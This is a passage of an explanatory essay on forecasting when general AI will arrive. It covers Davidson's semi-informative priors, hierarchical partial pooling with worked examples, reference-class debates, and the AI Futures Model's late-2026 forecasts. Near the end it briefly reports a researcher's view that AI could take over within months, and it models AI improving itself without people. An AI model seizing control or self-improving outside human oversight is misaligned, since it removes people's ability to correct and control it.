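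The compute forecasts are the most dated part of the report. In Davidson's central case, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion by 2036, and the price of compute falls 100-fold. Together, these imply a training run with about 22,000 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. At the fivefold annual growth since 2020, training runs would reach that size in a little over six years instead of sixteen. The reference classes are less dated because they don't depend on how quickly AI companies increase their spending.

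The starting date matters less when each trial is a calendar year. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could argue for a much earlier start because people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times. But technology advanced much more slowly in antiquity, and when Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, everything before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years and the forecast was 3.1%. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the forecast to 0.2%.

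### Giving weights to the rules

Davidson was unsure which rule was right, so he assigned weights to several, forming a distribution called a *hyperprior*. To update on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, he multiplied each rule's initial weight by the chance of no AGI by then under that rule, then rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. The following example starts with equal weights on three first-trial probabilities.

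| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after updating | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

If the weights stayed equal, the average chance of AGI by 2036 would be 9.5%. Updating the weights reduces it to 5.4%, mostly because the highest rate loses so much weight.

Davidson initially thought this updating was optional, but an example with a button convinced him otherwise. Suppose a button is equally likely to be one that never makes a sound or one that has a 50% chance of making a sound each time it is pressed. Someone who never changes these weights gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But they also think there is a 50% chance that the button can't make a sound at all, so the chance of hearing one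 can't exceed 50%. To be consistent, they have to become more confident with each silent press that the button never makes a sound.

Updating the weights is clearly right, but the record of failure distinguishes plausible classes as poorly as it did under Cheng's method. Equal initial weights on classes that give 1 in 300 and 1 in 170 change only to 53% and 47%, so the forecast still depends mainly on the initial weights, which come from judgement. The method also assumes that one rule is correct, the problem Monteith and colleagues identified, though this matters less when the evidence barely changes the weights.

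Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If that possibility starts with a 20% weight, its weight rises to 23% by 2020 when the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, and to 67% when the alternative is 1 in 10. He found the second increase implausibly large and took it as a strong reason to use a first-trial probability below 1 in 20.

His low, central and high forecasts combine all these choices.

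| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on starting in 1956 | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
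| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the initial weights by intuition. He considered the low and high forecasts quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious assumptions and the high one several aggressive ones. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The lower figure is now more relevant, and it is far below late-2026 forecasts that take account of what AI systems can do.

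### Reviewers' objections

Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by complaining about mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered, so readers have to search for them. The version of the report Davidson published three months later has a table of the main inputs near the beginning and an online tool for changing them. These make it easy to see how the inputs affect the forecast, but readers still need a reason to choose one set of inputs over another.

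Reviewers also suggested more reference classes, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and inventions imagined long before they were built, such as aircraft. Davidson listed them but wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities they would give. Including ancient ambitions would presumably lower the estimate a lot. Averaging limits the effect of adding one unusual class, but forecasters still have to judge which classes to include.

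A related worry is that the method would give too high a chance to things like finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs should be different in such cases, because no serious scientific field is trying to find the philosopher's stone, people have been looking for it for much longer, and it is more likely to be impossible. The reply is fair, but it shows again how much the method's results depend on the inputs.

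Another objection is that AI researchers build on earlier work, so each year of research doesn't have the same chance of success. AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. With two achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it is 6.9%. The forecast rises because the model makes success less likely in the early years and more likely later.

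This is a good answer if we have no idea how many achievements remain, but it fails if we know that several do. Suppose three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036. The chance of completing all three by then is only 0.8%. To judge how many remain, we have to look at the state of AI research, which Davidson had set aside.

One academic reviewer objected to combining everything into a single probability because this hides how confident the forecaster is. Davidson replied with an example in which preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted models, so the expected value of preparing is 0.6, and someone who maximises expected value would not prepare. But someone who wants to minimise their greatest possible regret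 would prepare, because they could lose 2 by not preparing and only 1 by preparing. Davidson accepted that a single probability isn't enough for the second decision maker, but thought that comparing decision rules would require a much more ambitious report.

A forecaster may also count the same failures twice. The first-trial probability should reflect what someone could reasonably have believed in 1956, but a forecaster in 2021 already knows that AGI didn't arrive. They might choose a low first-trial probability partly for that reason, then lower their estimate again when they update on the failures. Davidson acknowledged that this could have made his range too low. He suggested testing the method on other technologies by collecting developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the forecasts would have been well calibrated, but he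 left this for future research.

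## How partial pooling works and why its supporters favour it

The forecaster in the bestseller example had to guess how far the true rate in each class was from the chance for *Will*. Partial pooling replaces much of that guesswork with an estimate of how much the classes differ. If they seem to differ little, the method treats them almost as one large class. If they seem to differ a lot, each class's estimate depends mostly on its own record.

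### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose we have records of cost overruns on roads, railways and dams, and we want the average overrun for each type of project. With *no pooling*, we estimate each type's average from its own record alone. With *complete pooling*, we assume that all three types have the same true average and estimate it from all the projects together. With *partial pooling*, we allow each type its own true average but use all the records to estimate it. Gelman, Hill and Yajima, in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, describe this as shifting the estimates towards each other, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

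The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, explains complete, partial and no pooling in terms of how much the true averages vary between classes. Complete pooling assumes that they don't vary at all, and no pooling corresponds to infinite variation. Partial pooling estimates the variation, usually with a *hierarchical model*, in which each class has its own parameter and we also estimate the common distribution those parameters come from.

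### The normal model

Let y_j be the estimate from class j's own data, θ_j the class's true value, and s_j the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value. The simplest hierarchical model is:

y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the common mean and τ is the *between-class spread*, the standard deviation of the true values around μ. If we know μ and τ, the best estimate of θ_j is a weighted average of the class's own figure and the common mean:

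pooled estimate = w_j y_j + (1 − w_j) μ, where w_j = τ² / (τ² + s_j²)

A precise class estimate stays close to its original value, while one based on only a few cases moves most of the way to μ. The uncertainty remaining after pooling has a standard deviation of s_j√w_j, which is always less than s_j.

We usually have to estimate μ as well, by averaging the y_j with weights of 1/(τ² + s_j²). The bestseller forecaster's formula had the same form, with a guess for each class in place of τ².

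Suppose roads run 20% over budget on average, railways 50% and dams 80%, with standard errors of 5, 10 and 20 percentage points. If τ is 20 points, μ comes to 44%. The weight on the dams' own figure is 20²/(20² + 20²) = 0.5, so their pooled estimate is halfway between 80% and 44%, or 62%. The weight for roads is 20²/(20² + 5²) = 0.94, so their estimate moves only from 20% to 21%. Other values of τ give quite different results.

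| Between-class spread τ | Common mean μ | Roads | Railways | Dams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33% | 26% | 36% | 35% |
| 20 points | 44% | 21% | 49% | 62% |
| 100 points | 50% | 20% | 50% | 79% |

The largest τ produces almost no pooling. The smallest brings the three estimates within ten points of each other and puts dams just below railways, because the raw figure for dams, though the highest, is so imprecise.

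Partial pooling can also change the ranking of estimates in real data. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) estimated how common the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest recorded rate was 29% above what its age distribution would suggest, with a standard error of 30 points. Its pooled estimate was 3.5% above, which put it twelfth. The city with the second-highest recorded rate was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell to 19%.

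We can also estimate τ from the data. The estimates differ partly because the classes really differ and partly because of chance, so the variance of y_j around μ is τ² + s_j². We know roughly how much variation chance would produce, and any excess suggests real differences. For the roads, railways and dams, the observed variation matches the model's prediction when τ is about 26 points, though an estimate from three figures isn't very precise.

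### Eighteen baseball players

In 1972, the statistician John Tukey said that shrinkage would reduce errors by no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on baseball players' batting averages, the share of official attempts to hit the ball (at-bats) that produce a hit. They used 18 players' averages from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it, about 370 more at-bats each.

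Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, to make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates, because the simplest version of the method needs equal standard errors. They didn't try and discard other examples before choosing this one.

The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, with a mean of .265. Their standard deviation was about .070, and chance alone would produce about .066 over 45 at-bats. Because chance could account for most of the variation, the method moved every player's average about 80% of the way to the mean.

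| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the totals in ordinary batting averages as 0.077 and 0.022, taken from the pair's 1977 article on the same data. On either scale, shrinkage reduced the error by about 70%, far more than Tukey expected.

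But shrinkage didn't help Clemente. His raw average was .054 too high, and the shrunken estimate was .056 too low. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls this the "Clemente problem": the estimate for an unusually good player is pulled too far toward the average of a less talented group. One solution is to limit how far any estimate can move. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a limit of one standard error would give Clemente .334 and lose only about 10% of the overall improvement.

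The baseball data are better evidence for pooling in general than for partial pooling. Predicting .265 for everyone would have given a total squared error of about 0.024, barely worse than partial pooling's 0.022. The online statistics notes *Hierarchical Models* score the three methods by the average log probability they gave to each player's later results, where higher is better. No pooling scored −4.62, complete pooling −4.06 and partial pooling −4.01. Partial pooling has the advantage that nobody had to know beforehand that the players were so similar. If their abilities had differed widely, complete pooling would have done badly, while partial pooling would have moved the estimates much less towards the average.

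Pooling also reduces the stated uncertainty. Stan's analysis gives Clemente's ability an 80% interval of .300 to .473 without pooling and .249 to .349 with partial pooling. His later average of .346 falls within both intervals, but only just within the second. In a 1983 analysis that Albert describes, Morris's pooled intervals were much shorter than the usual ones but contained all 18 players' later averages, while the usual intervals missed one.

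### The James–Stein theorem

A mathematical result from before the baseball study explains why the improvement wasn't just luck. Suppose we have N independent estimates, each normally distributed around its own true value θ_j with the same known standard error s. Let ȳ be the average of the estimates, and S the sum of their squared distances from ȳ. The James–Stein estimate of θ_j is:

ȳ + (1 − (N − 3)s²/S)(y_j − ȳ)

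If N is at least four, the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true values are. If we shrink towards a point chosen in advance instead of ȳ, and measure S from that point, N − 3 becomes N − 2 and the theorem holds for three or more quantities. James and Stein proved this second version in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961). For one or two quantities, no method has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates for every set of true values.

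The theorem doesn't assume that the true values come from a common distribution, or that they are related at all. But the formula closely resembles partial pooling. The first bracket estimates τ²/(τ² + s²), the weight on a class's own figure, because (N − 3)/S estimates 1/(τ² + s²).

People found this paradoxical because Clemente and Munson bat independently, yet each hit by Clemente raises the average and therefore the estimate for Munson. The gain is larger when the true values are more similar, and there is almost none when they are very far apart. If they all equal a point chosen in advance, the expected total error is 2s² instead of Ns², which is a ninth as large for 18 quantities.

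The theorem only concerns the total error across all the estimates. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* used ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00, with a standard error of 1. Shrinkage reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. Someone who only wants to forecast AGI needs a separate argument that it won't be an outlier.

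### A model for AI milestones

A forecaster could apply the same model to the annual rates of Davidson's reference classes. It makes sense to use the natural logarithms of the rates, so that 1 in 1,000 is as far from 1 in 100 as 1 in 100 is from 1 in 10. Writing λ_j for the true annual rate in class j and y_j for the logarithm of its estimated rate, the model is:

y_j ~ Normal(ln λ_j, s_j²)

ln λ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

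ln λ_AI ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The rate for a typical class is e^μ, and a τ of 0.7 would mean that classes typically differ from it by a factor of two. (A log rate can in principle rise above zero, which would imply a probability above 1. This hardly matters for rates as low as Davidson's, and using log-odds would prevent it.)

The third line treats general AI as a new draw from the common distribution, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which class it belongs to. This requires the classes and general AI to be *exchangeable*, meaning that, given what we know in advance, swapping their labels wouldn't change the forecast.

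There are no past AGI successes to inform an estimate. Course notes from the University of Toronto discuss a similar problem with measurements from different counties. An estimate for a county with 30 measurements should rely heavily on that county's own data. With two measurements, it should rely mostly on the overall mean, and with none, it can rely only on the overall mean. AGI in 1956 was like the county with no measurements.

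The mean alone would make the forecast look too certain. We don't know μ exactly, and even if we did, the rate for AGI would differ from it by an unknown amount. The two variances add up:

variance of ln λ_AI = τ² + V, where V = 1 / Σ 1/(τ² + s_j²)

V is the uncertainty about μ. Suppose we want to forecast the average overrun for tunnels with no tunnel records. With τ at 20 points, the data for roads, railways and dams give a forecast of 44% with a standard deviation of √(20² + 13.4²) = 24 points. If we collected thousands more records for each of these three types, their standard errors would fall almost to zero, but the standard deviation for tunnels would only drop to 23 points. Adding new types of project would help a little more, but could never bring it below 20.

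This means that a longer list of mathematical conjectures would give a better estimate of the rate for conjectures but would hardly improve the forecast for AGI. Adding more reference classes would be more useful, because it would improve the estimates of both μ and τ.

The forecaster then updates on n years without AGI by multiplying the distribution for AGI's rate by (1 − λ)ⁿ and rescaling it. The chance of AGI within the next m years is 1 minus the average of (1 − λ)ᵐ over the updated distribution.

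This is the same kind of update as Davidson's. His virtual successes roughly correspond to standard deviations for the logarithm of AGI's rate, with one virtual success equivalent to about 1.3 and ten to about 0.3. In the hierarchical model, the standard deviation comes from τ and V instead of judgement, so greater disagreement between the classes automatically makes the forecast respond more to failures.

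So far, τ has been a single number. *Empirical Bayes* methods like the one in the baseball study estimate it from the data and then mostly treat it as known, which works better with many classes than with few. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a correction for the uncertainty in the amount of shrinkage, for a simplified case in which μ is known. The correction adds an error whose standard deviation is about a third of the distance the estimate has moved when there are 17 other cases, and equal to that distance when there are four.

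A fully Bayesian model gives μ and τ their own priors and averages over their plausible values. Stan's *Multilevel regression and poststratification* warns that such models can be hard to fit with few groups unless these priors are strong. Davidson had four classes, so the prior on τ could matter a great deal.

### Upper limits

Two of those four classes supplied only upper limits. A hierarchical model can include such a limit as a *censored observation*, a measurement known only to be below some value.

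When we have an estimate for a class, we judge each possible μ and τ by the probability density they give to that estimate. When we only have an upper limit, we use the probability that the estimate would fall below it. If b is the logarithm of the limit and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, this is:

P(y_j < b) = Φ((b − μ) / √(τ² + s_j²))

The probability is 98% if μ is two standard deviations below the limit, 50% if μ is at the limit and 16% if μ is one standard deviation above it. A limit of 1 in 130 therefore counts against a high μ but hardly at all against a low one. If we entered 1 in 130 as an ordinary estimate, it would wrongly pull a lower μ upwards. The model still needs some actual estimates or an informative prior, because upper limits alone would fit better and better as μ fell.

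The forecaster also has to decide whether the limit applies to the whole class or only to AGI. Davidson put AGI below 1 in 130 because it is only one of the developments that could transform society. If the same is true of other developments in the class, the limit belongs in the formula above. If the limit applies only to AGI, it should reduce the probability of high rates for AGI and leave μ unchanged.

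### Pooling and mixtures

A *mixture* is another way to use several classes. The forecaster assigns each class a probability of being the right one and averages their forecasts:

p(λ_AI) = q₁p₁(λ_AI) + q₂p₂(λ_AI) + …

Here q₁ is the probability that the first class is right, and p₁ is the distribution of AGI's rate if that class is right. Davidson used a hyperprior to do something similar with his rules.

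This assumes that exactly one class is right. If the candidates are annual rates of 1 in 300, 1 in 170 and 1 in 130, a simple mixture assigns zero probability to a rate of 1 in 220 or 1 in 1,000. But there is no obvious reason why AGI should be exactly as hard as a typical conjecture or a typical engineering goal. A hierarchical model allows AGI's rate to fall between the classes' rates or outside their range. A mixture can allow this too if each component is a wide distribution, but someone then has to choose the widths.

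Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, shows how the assumption can cause trouble. He imagines three overlapping circles and a category containing every point that lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is an imperfect guide to the category, but an equally weighted vote of all three is always correct. Bayesian model averaging assumes that a single circle produced the data, so it gradually puts all its weight on one circle, and its predictions get worse as data accumulate. The weight would also shift to one model if the models' error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

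In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues measured how much combining models improves on averaging them. They calculated that with 100 examples, model averaging makes a model with 95% accuracy 17 times as likely as one with 94%. Their own method covered 59,049 ways of weighting ten models. Across 50 classification datasets, average accuracy was 82.4% for a single model, 81.6% for averaging, and 83.9% for their simplest version of model combination. Boosting, an older method, reached 83.6%, so most of the improvement was available without a new Bayesian method.

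This supports partial pooling only indirectly. Monteith and colleagues learned their weights from many correct answers to the problem they were trying to solve, which is impossible for AGI. There is also little danger of nearly all the weight going to one of Davidson's classes, since decades of failure to build AGI barely favour one class over another. The relevant lesson is that assuming one model is right can worsen predictions when none of them is.

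A mixture is still the better choice when the possibilities are distinct. Davidson gave some weight to AGI being impossible, which would make its rate exactly zero, and a normal distribution for the logarithm of the rate can't represent zero. A forecaster who agrees could use a mixture of one case in which AGI is impossible and another in which its rate comes from the hierarchical model.

### The supporters' case

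Supporters of partial pooling argue that it removes the need to choose a single comparison. Gelman (2007) writes on a slide in *Hierarchical modeling* that "The hierarchical model represents your 'reference set'". Forecasters don't have to decide whether an engineering goal deserves twice the weight of a conjecture, because the model sets the weights based on how precise each estimate is and how much the classes differ.

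This improves on setting weights by intuition, but the data don't determine everything. The basic model gives no extra weight to a class for being more like AGI, although Davidson thought that ambitious technologies were much more informative than conjectures. A forecaster could account for relevance by replacing μ with a prediction based on some feature of each class. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* does this with age, shrinking each person's kidney score towards the usual score for their age. For AI, the feature might be how many people work on the problem. But the kidney data covered 157 people, and four reference classes are far too few to estimate the effect of such a feature reliably.

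Partial pooling also makes the forecast more uncertain when the classes' rates differ. Rates of 1 in 300, 1 in 170 and 1 in 130 have an average of about 1 in 177. Three classes that all had rates of 1 in 177 would have the same average but would be much better evidence that AGI's rate is close to it. A hierarchical model gives a wider forecast in the first case because τ is larger. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasts from reference classes are too precise. It also makes reference class tennis less of a problem, since each player's favourite class can go into the model and the forecast widens if the classes' rates differ.

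Partial pooling also reduces the effect of searching for an extreme class. Efron discusses a study that compared 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The gene with the strongest apparent difference scored 5.29, but his shrunken estimate was 4.11, because the highest score out of thousands probably reflects chance as well as a real difference. If the prior is correct, the estimate needs no further correction for choosing the gene by its high score. Efron regarded it as an open question how far this holds when the prior is itself an estimate. For reference classes, the protection also depends on pooling every class the forecaster looked at. Someone who examines twenty classes and reports only the four with the highest rates will still get a forecast that is too high.

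Finally, other people can see how much each assumption matters. For example, they can remove a reference class and recalculate the estimate, which nobody can do for Davidson's 1 in 300. With τ at 20 points in the overrun example, dams provide 22% of the weight in the common mean. If a critic removes dams as a poor comparison and keeps τ the same, the mean falls from 44% to 34%.

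## The case for causal models instead of reference classes

Partial pooling helps a forecaster use several reference classes at once, but it doesn't help if past cases are the wrong kind of evidence. Some forecasters think they are, so they try to work out what drives AI progress and how those causes are likely to change, rather than asking how long it took to resolve conjectures or develop ambitious technologies.

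### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a mailing list message, is an early and extreme statement of this view. He argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that nothing in the past is that similar to AI. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who tries to put a number on the date is "screwed". Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that useful comparisons don't need such similar cases. He also put Yudkowsky's claim in a reference class, that of predictions about events said to be unlike anything before them.

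By 2008 Yudkowsky had taken the more careful position that the right method depends on how well we understand the causes (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Engineers can predict each part of a moon rocket precisely, so they could calculate its path before anyone had launched one. Nobody can do that for a project like Kahneman's textbook, but such projects go wrong in similar ways, so the record of other projects is the best guide. Yudkowsky thought both methods fail when the causes change, as they would if AI began to improve itself. For such cases he proposed a *weak inside view*, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side.

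His main example is Moore's law, the trend for computer chips to double in power every couple of years. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers thinking at human speed had produced it, so he saw no reason for it to hold once minds a million times faster were designing the chips. He predicted that progress would then speed up, but not by how much. In his earlier dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character similarly criticizes Greek philosophers for comparing life and death with sleeping and waking, even though the causes are entirely different.

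This is a good reason to distrust a trend when its causes are about to change, but it doesn't give a date. Yudkowsky doubted that even perfect reasoning would let him predict how long an AI would take to solve a problem, so his argument counts against a numerical model of AI progress almost as much as against a reference class. The weak inside view also has no track record, since Yudkowsky couldn't think of a historical case in which it had clashed with a simple extrapolation. Hanson had doubts about extrapolation too, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

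### Reference classes depend on models

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that forecasters need a model of the world before they can choose a reference class. Suppose Tesla's shares stand at $1,800 and someone wants to forecast their price in six months. The past year's prices are clearly a bad guide, because they were between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of that time. The set of all shares would be worse, and the set of shares that have risen ninefold in a year is very small. Manheim would look at the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell the shares later at a fixed price, because these show how much traders expect the share price to move. In a forecasting tournament, he used option prices and easily beat people who had built their own models from historical data. But using option prices only makes sense to someone who already has a theory of how markets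 set prices.

His other example is predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A more relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but it has only one member. A demographer would probably start from the life expectancy of North Korean men and a political scientist from something like the last class, because they have different ideas about what kills dictators.

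Manheim is right about this, but that is no reason to abandon reference classes. He recommends consulting several models, and he expects causal understanding combined with reference classes to beat a naive search for better classes. His point does limit what partial pooling can do, because someone has to decide which classes belong in the hierarchical model. Including mathematical conjectures but not royal marriages, for example, depends on beliefs about what makes things hard to achieve.

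Daniel Kokotajlo, who had once urged people to use the outside view more, made a different complaint in 2021. He thought the term had come to cover too many things, including averaging several methods by feel and correcting for a suspected bias. Some people called a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra an outside view, while others called it an inside view. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. The experiments that earned the outside view its reputation tested reference classes, so they don't support the other methods.

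Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. This doesn't count against Davidson's forecast, which Kokotajlo cited as an example of using real reference classes with real data. Yudkowsky responded with a stricter test. He said that if a case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. AGI could well fail this test. The hierarchical model would then have a problem too, because it treats AGI's rate as one more draw from the distribution that produced the other rates.

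### What "not yet" leaves out

Even if the classes are suitable, a forecast based on them leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the estimated annual probability of AGI was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI. At the end of 2026, after 70 years, it is 1 in 370. In those six years AI went from GPT-3 to systems that solve open problems in mathematics, but the estimate would have fallen by the same amount if researchers had made no progress.

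Counting research effort or compute instead of years changes the number of failures, but the forecaster still uses only the inputs to AI research and the fact that it hasn't produced AGI. A hierarchical model has the same limitation, because it supplies a better starting distribution but updates it on the same run of failures.

Davidson deliberately left out the rest because he wanted a starting point. But forecasters now have several measures of how close AI is to doing its own research, and it would be strange not to use them.

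### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped build, simulates how AI takes over the work of improving AI. It first extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks would be enough for an Automated Coder. It then moves the date later to account for slower growth in compute or staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with the research.

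After that, the important skill is *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments. The model estimates how long AI will take to match the taste of the best human researcher, at which point it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. It then estimates how quickly AI improves itself without people. The forecasters give each parameter a range, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and look at the spread of dates.

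The full model has 33 parameters, but the basic feedback loop is easier to see in a version with eight, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

S is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and S′ is how fast it is growing. L is the amount of human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher β means further improvements get harder more quickly.

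In the second equation, CS is *effective compute*, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Better software therefore raises f, which speeds up research and improves the software further. With METR's inputs, which are mostly educated guesses, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

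The AI Futures Project also admits that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of these guesses is the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had reduced this requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. (This was for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.)

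The forecast also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose a milestone is twelve doublings away and the next doubling will take five months.

| Length of each doubling | Time until the milestone |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 3.0 years |
| Same as the last | 5.0 years |
| 10% longer than the last | 8.9 years |

In the first row, the total can never exceed 50 months, however many doublings the milestone requires, because 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50. At 50 months, the time horizon becomes infinite. The project defends this kind of curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the trend must rise steeply at some point. But nobody knows when, and METR notes that changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

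Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, would add nearly two years.

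Each forecaster then weighted the three methods by judgement, much as Davidson weighted his rules. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but accepted that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them.

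### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the *increase*. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November.

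In response, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027, while a simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September. They all now think 2027 is likely, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo expected it sooner than his colleagues did, but gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

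The February date deserves less trust than Lifland and colleagues' broader judgement about 2027. It comes from discarding simulations that didn't match the evidence, which is a reasonable way to update, but only a small fraction of them remained, and the model that produced them had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

Davidson's central forecast for 2036 was 8%, or 4.6% after 2025 had passed without AGI. His milestone is broader than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to replace people who do AI research. Unlike Davidson, Lifland and colleagues also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Their 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is a closer comparison, but still many times higher than his figure.

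Other people also changed their forecasts after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings, but a few days later published one of the most detailed sceptical responses. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* points out that METR's study of the automation of AI research doesn't show that an AI able to do such research would soon surpass experts in everything else, because it might need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect.

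Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. In one model, doubling the usual compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He doubts the staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, too. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he converts to a speed-up factor of only about 1.3. But that survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

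These objections considerably weaken the case for 2027, especially for AI that outperforms experts in every field, but they don't make Davidson's figure look right. METR's Thomas Kwa built the eight-parameter model partly because he thought the larger one was too sensitive. He still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

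### How much a causal model leaves to choose

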